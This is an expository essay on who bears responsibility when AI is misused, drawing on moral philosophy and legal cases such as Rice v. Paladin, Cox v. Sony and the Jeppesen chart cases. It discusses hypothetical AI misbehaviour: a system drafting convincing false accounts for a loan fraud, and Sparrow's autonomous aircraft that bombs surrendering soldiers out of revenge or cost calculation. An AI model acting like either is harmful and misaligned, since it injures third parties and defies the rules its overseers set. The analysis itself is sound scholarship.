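# Who is responsible when AI is misused: the system, its makers or its users

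## What it takes to hold someone responsible

Responsibility for the misuse of AI covers who is to blame, who should be punished and who should pay for the damage. The usual candidates are the developer that trained the system, the deployer that offers it in a service and the user who gave it the task. A few writers add the system itself. Older technology rarely raised the question in this form, because the skill needed for a crime belonged to a person. But generative AI can now draft legal briefs and write working computer code, tasks that used to take years of training, as Just Security's legal guide *Artificial Guilt?* points out. A person who misuses such training can lose their job, licence or liberty, but an AI system has none of these to lose.

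Suppose a man wants a large bank loan for a company that barely trades, and he needs false accounts that will convince the bank. He can use a calculator to make the columns add up, but he has to invent every figure himself. He can learn how accounts fit together from a textbook, if he is willing to study. He can also pay a crooked accountant to work out what a healthy company of that size should earn and make the invented sales, stock and tax figures agree with each other, or he can describe the company to an AI system and ask it to do the same.

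The accountant can turn him away. If she agrees, she risks prison. Section 17 of England's Theft Act 1968 sets a maximum sentence of seven years for anyone who dishonestly falsifies accounting records for gain or to cause a loss. Her profession can act against her too. The regulator fined Russell McBurnie, a former finance director of the accountancy group RSM Tenon, £57,000 and excluded him from the profession for five years after he admitted misconduct over the company's financial statements (Ellis, *RSM Tenon finance director banned and fined*). The Australian liquidator Peter Amos got four years in prison for stealing $3 million from clients and then lost his membership of his professional body (Wilson, 2026, *CA ANZ terminates membership of jailed ex-liquidator*).

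Nobody can do any of this to a calculator or a textbook. The AI system does the accountant's work, and its developer can train it to refuse some requests, but it holds no licence and no court can imprison it.

### Causing a harm, answering for it and paying for it

The word "responsible" covers several relations, and one often holds without the others. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate them with a scheme adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The least demanding is causing the harm. On their test, something is a cause of a harm if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to bring the harm about. If the bank lends the money and is never repaid, the false accounts pass this test, as does the loan officer who skipped a check, and the calculator may pass it too. Porter and colleagues treat causing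 a harm as necessary for blame but never sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and causes an explosion they had no reason to expect, and who may well deserve no blame.

Moral responsibility means being an appropriate target of blame or praise. Answerability is weaker. Someone is answerable if others can ask them to explain and justify what they did. Philosophers use the word in at least three ways, and this is the plainest. An honest accountant who signed the accounts because a fraudster showed her forged bank statements still has to explain why she signed, and her explanation may clear her. Liability is a legal duty to pay or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral blame. The accountant's firm may owe the bank money even if none of the partners knew about the fraud.

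A death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 showed that one of these relations can hold without the others. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the backup driver was distracted by a streaming device. Prosecutors charged the driver but found no basis for a criminal case against the company, which settled with the family. Porter and colleagues do not dispute that the driver was negligent. They object that she alone carried the legal guilt, while earlier decisions, such as how much protection to build into the car, received less attention. They call a person in her position a "liability sink". The person nearest to the machine is the easiest to find, but others may also be at fault.

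"Responsibility" can also mean a duty, as in "the auditor's responsibilities". Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can have tasks in this sense, but no moral or legal duties. If they are right, a company cannot hand its duties to the software along with the work.

### When blame is fair

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame. The person must have had enough control over what they did, and they must have known enough about what they were doing.

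Control is missing if the fraudster has threatened to hurt the accountant's children. It is also missing under hypnosis. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who give the best-known account of control, explain that a hypnotised person would have done the same thing whatever reasons there were against it. On their view, control requires that the process behind the behaviour respond to reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. A calculator plainly does not meet this requirement. An AI system is harder to judge, since it may respond differently to a request that openly mentions fraud than to one that does not. It is debatable whether a trained refusal counts as responding to a moral reason. Porter and colleagues take the standard position that AI systems are not moral agents. Defenders of this position variously argue that the systems lack consciousness, sentience, understanding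 or reasons of their own. Most philosophers who do allow for artificial moral agents still stop short of calling them morally responsible.

The knowledge condition has several parts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill. Mary is standing on it, falls and breaks her arm. To blame John, it seems we have to suppose that he was aware of four things: what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow, and that he could have done something else. Philosophers dispute each requirement. For example, some think he must have foreseen a broken arm, while others think it is enough to foresee some injury to somebody. This matters for anyone who supplies know-how, because suppliers often foresee that someone will misuse it but rarely foresee who or how.

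Ignorance does not always excuse, either. If John thought the button was a light switch because he had thrown away the instructions unread, most people would blame him for not knowing. They would also blame an accountant who deliberately never opens the bank statements. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that such carelessness is blameworthy only if it was done knowingly or resulted from an earlier act that was. Few real wrongdoers would meet that standard, and many philosophers take this as a reason to reject it. They hold that a person's belief can be enough for blame even if they were not thinking of it at the time.

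Both conditions rest on a view of what blame is. The most influential such view comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, whose lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) starts from ordinary feelings. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I will resent him less. Resentment is a reaction to the attitude behind the act, and it expresses a demand that other people show some goodwill, or at least no ill will.

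A person can escape such a demand in two ways. He may have what later philosophers call an excuse: he slipped or did not know, and so met the demand after all. Or he may be exempt because it makes no sense to press the demand on him, as with a small child or a person suffering from a delusion. People tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude towards those who are exempt. They see someone to be "managed or handled or cured or trained", and they may talk to him without being able to reason with him. Gary Watson later spelled out the assumption that a demand has a point only if its recipient can understand it.

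A reprimand is the clearest example, because it works by getting the wrongdoer to see the wrong and care about it. It is also a professional sanction. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, ICAEW (2025), lists a "severe reprimand" for a trainee who had copied a colleague's work in a mock exam. Apart from the embarrassment and the mark on the record, a reprimand has no effect on someone who cannot see the wrong or care about it.

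T. M. Scanlon and several others hold that bad conduct can deserve blame even when the offender cannot be expected to see that it is bad. Some of them regard blame as a kind of protest, which may be worth making even to someone who will never understand it. They still require the conduct to reflect the offender's own judgements about what matters, which rules out blaming a calculator but leaves it unclear whether an AI system can be blamed. Moritz Schlick went much further in 1930, arguing that asking who is responsible only means asking whom to punish or reward to improve behaviour. On that view, it would be hard to say why retraining a machine should not count as holding it responsible. Strawson replied that an account based on social usefulness alone leaves out something vital in what people mean by guilt and desert. He did allow for intermediate cases, such as young children, whom parents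 partly train and partly treat as already able to do wrong. The balance shifts as the child grows up.

### What sanctions are for

A sanction is any penalty for wrongdoing, such as a reprimand, a fine, the loss of a licence or prison. Under section 57 of the *Sentencing Act 2020*, courts in England and Wales must usually consider five purposes when sentencing an adult: punishment, the reduction of crime (including by deterrence), reform, protection of the public, and reparation to people affected by the crime. These purposes require quite different things of whoever is sentenced.

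Punishment as desert imposes a burden on an offender because the wrong merits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) explains that the burden is deliberate and carries condemnation, which separates a criminal sentence from a parking ticket. Punishment of this kind therefore needs an offender who meets the conditions for blame and has something to lose, such as liberty, money or time.

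Deterrence works only on someone who can foresee the penalty, wants to avoid it and can change course. That person need not be the offender, since other liquidators may be deterred by reading about Peter Amos. But if deterrence were the whole justification for punishment, it could in principle support punishing an innocent person whom the public believed guilty. Hart's solution was to separate the question of why a society has a system of punishment from the question of whom it may punish. A society may have the system for the good it does and still punish only those who have broken the law.

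Some accounts of reform require more of the offender than others. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff argues that punishment should be a secular penance that brings offenders to recognise the wrong, repent and make amends. This requires a mind that can repent. Critics reply that a forced apology is worth little, and that a liberal state should not concern itself with its citizens' characters. If reform only means better behaviour afterwards, anything whose behaviour can change can be reformed.

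Preventing a repeat of the offence requires the least. A prison cell keeps the accountant away from clients whatever she thinks about her crime, and taking away the fraudster's calculator would be just as effective. Some theorists deny that prevention is an aim of punishment. Finally, compensation requires money and someone a court can order to pay it. The bank is as well off with an insurer's cheque as with the accountant's savings, which is why the duty to compensate can fall on people who did nothing wrong.

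### Legal terms and two default rules

Most crimes require a guilty mind, which lawyers call *mens rea*: the defendant must have acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. An accountant whom a fraudster fooled with false figures does not have one. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken. To win damages for it, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and thereby caused the harm. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was at fault, and makers of defective products often face it. Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for another's wrong, typically an employer for an employee's. Only a legal person can be held responsible in any of these ways, meaning anything that can hold legal rights and duties, own property and be sued. Human beings and companies are legal persons, but AI systems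 are not.

Two rules of thumb settle most cases about tools and know-how. When someone misuses a tool, the user is responsible, or the maker if the tool was defective. Just Security notes that criminal law has traditionally targeted whoever operates a technology. When an educated adult misuses what they were taught, that adult is responsible and the teacher usually is not. For example, a lecturer who taught bookkeeping to an accountant who later commits fraud had no control over how she used it and did not know of the fraud. Even suspecting that some students would become dishonest would not normally make the lecturer responsible, because an accomplice generally has to intend to help the crime, not just know that others may misuse the help.

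The AI system gives the fraudster what can be called usable intelligence, meaning a plan, judgement, piece of advice or program that the system works out for the asker's own situation, ready to act on. A textbook leaves the reader to apply its general knowledge, but here the system has already done that work.

The tool rule works well enough for the fraudster. He supplied the aim and meant to deceive the bank, so he is guilty even if he cannot read a balance sheet. The rule is harder to apply to the maker. These accounts do harm because they are convincing, so the AI is not defective in the way that a calculator that adds wrongly is, and the developer did not choose the figures. Just Security suggests that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers from criminal liability, and that its many lawful uses make it hard to show that developers intended a crime.

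A developer might therefore prefer to be compared with the lecturer, who gave a general training and knew nothing of this client. But the comparison only partly holds. The lecturer goes free partly because the accountant can be held to account, and nobody fills the accountant's role when the fraudster uses an AI system. The lecturer is also no longer involved by the time the fraudster seeks help, whereas a company that hosts an AI system is still running it while it writes the accounts. The case is still not a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems due but which nobody can fairly be blamed for, because the fraudster is plainly to blame. But he no longer needs the consent of a second person who could go to prison for the fraud, as he did when he had to hire an accountant.

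## Manuals, charts and experts: responsibility for supplying know-how before AI

A lecturer who taught an accountant her trade is not held responsible when she falsifies accounts, even though she could not have done it without those lessons. The best-known explanation comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959). In one example, A drops a lighted cigarette in the bracken and starts a small fire. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames, A has burned down the forest. If B deliberately pours petrol on them, B, not A, has burned it down. Hart and Honoré concluded that the search for a cause normally stops at a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who exploits a situation that an earlier person created. Lawyers say that such an act breaks the chain of causation.

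The rule fits the way people generally treat adults, as able to choose what they do. A trained accountant, unlike a breeze that fans a fire, can decide not to falsify accounts. Courts sometimes apply the rule strictly. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had handed someone a syringe of heroin, because the man who died was an adult who knew what was in the syringe and chose to inject himself.

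The chain of causation holds if the later act was not free or not informed. Someone who gives a loaded gun to a small child, or tricks a nurse into injecting poison, has caused the death that follows. The chain can also hold if the earlier person had a duty to guard against what happened. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out and left his client's house unlocked, and an English court made him pay for what a thief took. A supplier who wants the crime to happen can be guilty as an accomplice even if the help did not cause the crime.

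### Intending to help a crime

Under US federal law, according to Just Security, an accomplice must want the crime to succeed and take an active step to further it. A locksmith who teaches an evening class is not an accomplice, just as the bookkeeping lecturer is not, but he becomes one if he shows a burglar how to open a particular door so that the burglary will succeed. Intent is usually the hard part to prove, because suppliers rarely admit what they wanted.

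In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, a famous American case about criminal know-how, the publisher admitted, though only for the sake of argument, that it had intended to help murderers. On the night of 3 March 1993, James Perry killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Horn's ex-husband had hired Perry because he wanted Trevor's $2 million injury settlement. More than a year earlier, Perry had ordered *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual on contract killing, from Paladin's catalogue. The judges matched a long list of his steps to the manual's instructions.

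The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders, the civil counterpart of being an accomplice. Paladin argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claim. The two sides agreed on a set of facts so that the trial judge could rule on that question alone. For this motion only, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan murders for hire. The trial judge still dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision in 1997 and sent the case back for trial.

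Paladin relied on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected advocacy of lawbreaking unless it is meant to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. The appeals judges replied that this covers arguing that violence is right, not teaching people how to commit it. Other courts had already denied free-speech protection to a seller of drug-making instructions and the distributors of a computer program for recording and analysing illegal bets. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), a speaker at anti-tax seminars could invoke free speech for his general attacks on the tax laws, but not for the false returns he had directly helped to prepare.

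The judges in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* also thought a jury could find intent without Paladin's concession. The book described itself as an instruction book on murder and repeatedly encouraged the reader to go through with it. Paladin promised in its catalogue that the book would reveal how to do the job without getting caught, and in practice people could buy it only by mail order. The judges did not believe Paladin's suggestions for how law-abiding people might use the book.

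The judges limited their ruling. In a civil case, they said, the crime need only be a natural consequence of what the defendant did, which is easier to prove than a criminal accomplice's intent. But they accepted that free speech might require more when someone publishes to a wide audience, so that foreseeing misuse, or knowing that it could happen, would not be enough. They expected claims over news reports, films that inspire copycats and manuals for lawful activities nearly always to fail. The Supreme Court refused to hear Paladin's appeal in April 1998, as the Southern Poverty Law Center's *Murder By the Book* reported, and Paladin settled the following year. No jury decided what the company had intended, and the case is of little use against a supplier who did not want anyone to commit the crime.

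### Businesses that know about the crimes

Most suppliers of that kind sell to everybody on the same terms and know that a few of their customers are criminals. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook because the group used their services to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that liability required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing" (quoted by Just Security). Offering a general service that terrorists also use, or failing to do more to keep them off it, is not enough to count as such participation.

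Two American prosecutions show how a company might cross that line. The Justice Department seized the classified-advertising site Backpage in 2018 and charged seven people who helped to create or manage it. According to the indictment, staff removed explicit wording from prostitution advertisements before publishing them, and coached advertisers on getting round the site's rules. Two executives pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. The main charge required much the same intent as being an accomplice.

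The delivery company FedEx, by contrast, was not convicted. In 2014, prosecutors charged it with shipping drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without valid prescriptions. They alleged that FedEx had continued even after warnings from drug regulators and Congress and the arrest of some of the pharmacies' owners. The prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

Just Security draws three markers of intent from the contrast between Backpage and FedEx. The first is how detailed the help was. Backpage rewrote individual advertisements, while FedEx carried parcels. The second is whether the help mainly served criminals. Advice on disguising a prostitution advertisement is useful only to someone selling prostitution, but FedEx gave the pharmacies the same delivery service as every other customer. The third is whether the company built its business around the crime. Backpage pursued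 the prostitution market after its rival Craigslist left it, whereas the pharmacies were a small part of FedEx's business.

The markers are sensible, but the FedEx half of the comparison is weaker than it looks. The prosecutors never explained why they dropped the case, and no court ruled on whether FedEx had the necessary intent. Its competitor UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. FedEx also had an unusual point in its favour, because drug-enforcement agents who dealt with it regularly had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies in general.

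The Supreme Court gave a firmer answer about knowledge in *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, over music its subscribers shared illegally. Cox had received more than 163,000 infringement notices in two years, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook*. It issued warnings and suspended some accounts, but the record companies thought this inadequate and won a verdict of about a billion dollars. The Court overturned the verdict. It held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement, or that the service has no substantial lawful use.

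In *Cox*, the Court held that a provider is not liable merely because it keeps serving even subscribers it knows are infringers, as Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* explains. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* mentions possible implications for generative AI. AI developers will cite the decision, since their systems have many lawful uses. But the decision concerns copyright and an internet provider that only carries what its customers send each other. It does not settle whether a company is liable for material its own system writes, least of all in a case about fraud or murder.

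### Know-how that is wrong

A supplier who meant no harm can still be sued if the know-how is wrong. In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to identify safe ones. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, Putnam, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the text. Judge Sneed (1991) rejected all their claims in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*.

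The strict liability claim failed because strict liability applies only to products. Sneed reasoned that the paper and print of a book may be a product but the ideas in it are not, and that authors would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for every injury regardless of fault. The mushroom hunters proposed a narrower rule for books that teach dangerous physical activities, but Sneed thought nobody could draw such a line because ideas are so often tied to action. The negligence claim failed because he held that a publisher has no duty to check the facts in its books. But a publisher can take on such a duty. An earlier California court had held *Good Housekeeping* liable over a defective product because the magazine had examined it and given it a seal of approval.

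The mushroom hunters' better argument was that courts had already treated flight charts as products. Jeppesen, which published thousands of them, had lost several cases on this point. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), an off-duty airline pilot, Willard Wahlund, was flying his father and six-year-old son in his own plane when he decided to land at Martinsburg, West Virginia. His Jeppesen chart showed a full instrument landing system there, but the airport lacked the beam that guides a plane's descent. The plane hit a ridge and all three died.

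The jury found Wahlund negligent but decided that Jeppesen's mistake, not his, was the legal cause of the crash. Judge Davis let the verdict stand. The result fits Hart and Honoré's rule, because Wahlund chose freely to land there but the chart had misinformed him. Davis called the charts products because Jeppesen mass-produced them and sold them without tailoring them to anyone. A company that does this can insure itself against accidents and treat the premiums as a cost of production. If a firm supplies data under an individually tailored arrangement, the data may be a service instead, and strict liability would not apply.

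Later courts held Jeppesen responsible even when other people had made mistakes. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the company argued that it had only republished the government's landing procedure. The judges answered that Jeppesen had turned the government's text into a picture and sold it as complete. That reasoning could matter for AI systems, which also rework other people's information into a form that is easier to use.

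*Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (Gates, 1985), a Californian case, concerned pilots who had arguably misused a Jeppesen chart. On a snowy night in December 1972, their business jet struck a 2,257-foot hill near Adirondack Airport in New York. The chart did not show the hill, although Jeppesen's own manual called for the highest points. It did show a neighbouring hill of 1,991 feet, which the plane was high enough to clear at about 2,140 feet. The crew had gone below the legal minimum altitude, and the jury put all the negligence on them. Judge Gates reversed the judgment because the trial judge had not let the jury consider strict liability. He wrote that a manufacturer must expect some misuse of its product and take reasonable precautions against the harm.

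Sneed did not dispute the chart cases. He compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use a compass. This is not very convincing as a description of how people use charts and guides. A mushroom hunter who matches a cap against a description relies on the book much as a pilot relies on a chart, and can just as easily die of a mistake in it. The distinction makes more sense as a way to protect books in general, though it disadvantages the few readers whom a bad one injures.

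### An answer written for one person

The AI system that produces the fraudster's false accounts does not fit neatly into any of these categories. When someone asks it how company accounts work in general, it is most like a book, and Sneed's worry about discouraging speech applies fairly well. But the developer's own system composes the answer, while Putnam only published other people's text. A developer that advertises its system as reliable help with tax or medicine may also have vouched for it, roughly as *Good Housekeeping* did for the products it endorsed.

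An AI system could be called a product because the developer supplies the same model to many people, some of whom act on its output without checking it. Sneed suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. Each answer, however, is tailored to one customer, like the data that Davis thought might be a service. A court could therefore treat the system as a product and the answer as a service.

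Even if the system counted as a product, the defrauded bank would still have to find a defect in a system that worked well. The misuse in *Fluor* was also careless flying rather than crime. The bank's best argument may be a point Gates made in passing, that a perfectly manufactured product can be defective because it lacks a safety device. Training a model to refuse obvious fraud could be seen as such a device.

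The help the fraudster receives is closest to personal advice. A human accountant who gave him that advice in order to help the fraud would be an accomplice, and she could have refused. Investigators in Florida have since raised the same comparison with a human accomplice after a mass shooting. The developer's position is different, because an AI system gives detailed help to everyone and nobody at the company decides to give it to this particular man. Detailed help counted against Backpage because its employees had to rewrite the advertisements themselves, which showed what they wanted. On the other two markers, a general-purpose system resembles FedEx.

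US prosecutors seem unlikely to extend the law to cover this. Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital assets, but Just Security expects the department to take a similar view of AI. Unless the developer adapted its system for fraud or encouraged fraudsters to use it, the man gets the kind of help an accomplice would give, but nobody else has the intent that would make them an accomplice. To recover money from the developer, the bank will probably have to argue negligence or product liability, which don't require proof that anyone at the company wanted the fraud to succeed.

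## The autonomous weapon and the argument that nobody is responsible

The man with the false accounts is plainly guilty, but some philosophers think that other harms involving AI will have no guilty party. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) gives the best-known example. An aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that nothing malfunctioned. The AI understood the situation and had reasons, though bad ones. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or it wanted revenge for robots destroyed earlier in the battle. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

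Sparrow uses "autonomous weapon" to mean a machine that acts on something like its own beliefs, desires and values, and revises them as it learns. He leaves open whether anyone will ever build one, and asks who would be responsible for what it did. He excludes a missile that steers itself towards a target someone else has picked, which he thinks raises no new moral question.

### Ruling out the programmer, the officer and the machine

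Sparrow's first premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes. He regards this as the least respect an army owes its enemy, and thinks an army that ignores it treats the enemy "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and war crimes could not be prosecuted if nobody was responsible for them. Sparrow accepts that blameless accidents happen in every war, so he objects to kinds of weapon that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines are already such weapons, because nobody decides whom they kill. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, disputes that autonomous weapons are especially disrespectful and calls the supposed difference between them and accepted weapons illusory.

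Sparrow then looks for someone to hold responsible. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, a machine that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

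The obvious alternative is to hold the officer who sent the weapon into battle responsible. Armies would like to do this, just as they hold an officer who orders an artillery barrage responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow objects that a shell does not choose where to land. An officer's orders influence an autonomous weapon but do not determine what it does, and if it really picks its own targets, he thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer for its choice.

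Sparrow last considers whether the machine itself could be responsible. He argues that nobody can be responsible unless others could punish them, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. The suffering must also matter morally, so that people would feel they had done a machine a serious injustice if a court discovered it had punished the wrong one. He doubts that any machine will meet this condition. A machine that did would be a moral person, and its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, so an army could no longer use it to avoid losing soldiers.

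To explain how all three can escape responsibility, Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier. A child can make decisions that his commander does not control, but he does not understand their moral significance well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks intelligent weapons will be in the same position for the foreseeable future, too independent for anyone else to be responsible for their actions but not developed enough to be responsible themselves. An army could declare the officer responsible, but it would risk punishing her for something she could not control. He concludes that deploying such weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer.

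He thinks requiring a human to approve every attack would only postpone the problem. Air combat may become too fast for human decisions, and an enemy can jam the radio link. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer to identify hostile aircraft.

The weakest step is Sparrow's claim that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. James Perry, the contract killer who followed the *Hit Man* manual, acted autonomously, and the man who hired him was still responsible for the murders. Sparrow could reply that this man wanted the victims dead, whereas the officer did not want anyone to bomb prisoners. That is a fair reply, but it changes the question to whether someone can be to blame for releasing a dangerous agent without wanting the harm it does.

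### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, had already reached a similar conclusion about much more ordinary machines. He began with the usual rule for tools. If someone burns down his house with a normal candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias attributed the difference to who has control. A device's instructions, written or implied, describe how it will behave, and the user takes over control by relying on them.

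A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory has no fixed list of behaviours to put in the instructions. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot dog learns that it can save battery power by galloping, and it runs into a small child. Neither the owner nor the manufacturer had instructed the dog to gallop.

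Matthias described how programmers had gradually given up control. In a conventional program, they write every instruction and can find the one that caused a mistake. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its designers have to test it on examples to find out what it will do. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, can continue while people are using the system. Some errors are then unavoidable, because the system has to try actions that may turn out badly. Matthias concluded that for a growing class of machine actions nobody has enough control to be responsible, and he called this the responsibility gap. He did not think society could realistically give up such machines.

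His account of the technology has held up well. Today's language models are neural networks, and their developers still learn much about their behaviour by testing them. But a developer can know that a harm is possible without knowing when it will happen. Nobody could have predicted that the lift would strand this executive on this day, but its manufacturer could have predicted that it would sometimes keep people waiting.

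Another of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsies. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. A healthy patient who is told she has cancer suffers because of a trade-off the designers made deliberately. If it was the right trade-off, nobody is to blame for her distress, but that is because the designers chose well, not because they lacked control.

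### Wanting someone to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), distinguished compensation from deserved punishment, both of which victims may want. The law can provide compensation by making a company pay without proof of fault, or by setting up an insurance fund. Deserved punishment is much harder to provide.

Danaher's argument relies partly on a psychological claim, that people who suffer harm tend to look for a culprit who deserves punishment. As robots take over more work, they will cause more of the harm, and people will want to blame them or their makers. But Danaher holds that deserved punishment requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. He doubts that robots have the necessary mental states, and expects that the makers of highly autonomous robots will often have neither intended the harm nor consciously risked it. Large teams build these machines,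 so each member may deserve only a little of whatever blame remains. People will then want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, which he calls a retribution gap.

The psychological evidence is fairly strong. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's rules, even at a cost to themselves. They also tend to match the punishment to the offender's blameworthiness, even when they say they favour deterrence. Danaher points out that after the 2008 financial crisis, fining banks did not satisfy the public, and many people wanted individual bankers punished.

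A retribution gap is less clearly an injustice. Danaher concedes that someone who believes in deserved punishment has nothing to complain about if nobody deserves it, since no guilty person has escaped. He worries more about how people will react. They may pick a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. In a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy. Danaher fears that manufacturers might exploit this by designing robots to attract blame that the manufacturers deserve. He does not object to autonomous robots as such, and notes that opponents of retributive punishment might welcome the gap as a chance to win people over.

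### Taking a risk knowingly

Sparrow's officer knows that she cannot predict what the weapon will do. In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) argue that this knowledge can be enough to make her responsible. They compare her to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car during the seizure, but he knew beforehand that he might have one, weighed this against his wish to drive and drove anyway.

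Lauwaert and Oimann also use the example of a child soldier, but draw the opposite conclusion from Sparrow. If an officer arms a child who then kills civilians, they expect most people to hold the officer responsible. This seems right. Sparrow excuses the officer because he cannot control the child, but that lack of control is a large part of why giving the child a gun is so reckless.

The reply works less well when the risk was worth taking. The driver is to blame because he should not have been driving. But if autonomous aircraft killed far fewer prisoners than human pilots do, an officer who chose them might have made the best decision available, and one of them could still bomb a surrendering column. Danaher denies that it is always reckless to release an autonomous machine that might do harm, partly because nobody applies that standard to other useful devices. Even a reckless officer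 has not done the same wrong as a pilot who deliberately kills prisoners. Lauwaert and Oimann themselves accept that there may be a responsibility gap if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

The remaining gap consists of harm that nobody could have foreseen and harm from reasonable risks, both of which people have always had to live with. Sparrow's case seems worse because the killing looks deliberate. But if the machine really can take revenge, it is hard to see why it should not be to blame. Otherwise, the bombing is closer to a terrible accident. His argument depends on a machine that acts deliberately enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but is not responsible itself. A child may be like this, but even a child's independence does not excuse the adult who armed him.

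### Does a gap matter?

The philosopher Peter Königs doubts that responsibility gaps are a real problem. Lauwaert and Oimann offer two reasons to think a gap might not be a disaster. Engineers can often stop a machine from repeating a mistake even if nobody is punished. Punishing a killer is also only one way to affirm the victim's worth, and a funeral is another.

Blame matters more before an accident than the point about repairs suggests. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, warn that people who expect to escape blame have less reason to take care. Repairs also come too late for the first victims. A funeral honours the dead but does not give their relatives the explanation Sparrow thinks they are owed.

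Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, denies that there is a gap and proposes a forward-looking responsibility to put things right. This would help victims, but it doesn't settle whether anyone is to blame, because someone can be given the job of repairing a harm without having done anything wrong.

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), trace much of the dispute to an older disagreement about responsibility. Some philosophers think a person's control and knowledge determine whether they are responsible, and that blame should be based on these facts. Others, influenced by Strawson, think responsibility itself depends on people's practices of holding each other responsible. If the second group is right, society might close a responsibility gap by changing its practices. The obvious objection is that practices can be mistaken. Small children would not become blameworthy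 if most people started blaming them, and the same presumably goes for chatbots. Defenders usually answer that blame must also be fitting, but then they have to explain what makes it fitting to blame a machine or its maker.

### Too many responsible people

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener thinks that AI makes too many people responsible, not too few. He means answerable rather than blameworthy. On his view, someone is answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and some assurance that he took care.

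If the lorry drives itself, many people may be in a similar position. Engineers wrote the software, testers looked for unusual situations where it might fail, and compliance officers checked it against the rules. Others designed the alerts that prompt the person in the cab to pay attention. Kiener thinks the difficulty is how to deal with so many answerable people in practice.

This is a good account of what victims are owed, but it does not fill the gap that Danaher described. Twenty people each explaining that they were careful will not satisfy parents who want someone punished. Kiener allows that a blameless driver can say little more than that he did his best and the failure was beyond his control, and a company could easily turn that answer into a standard letter.

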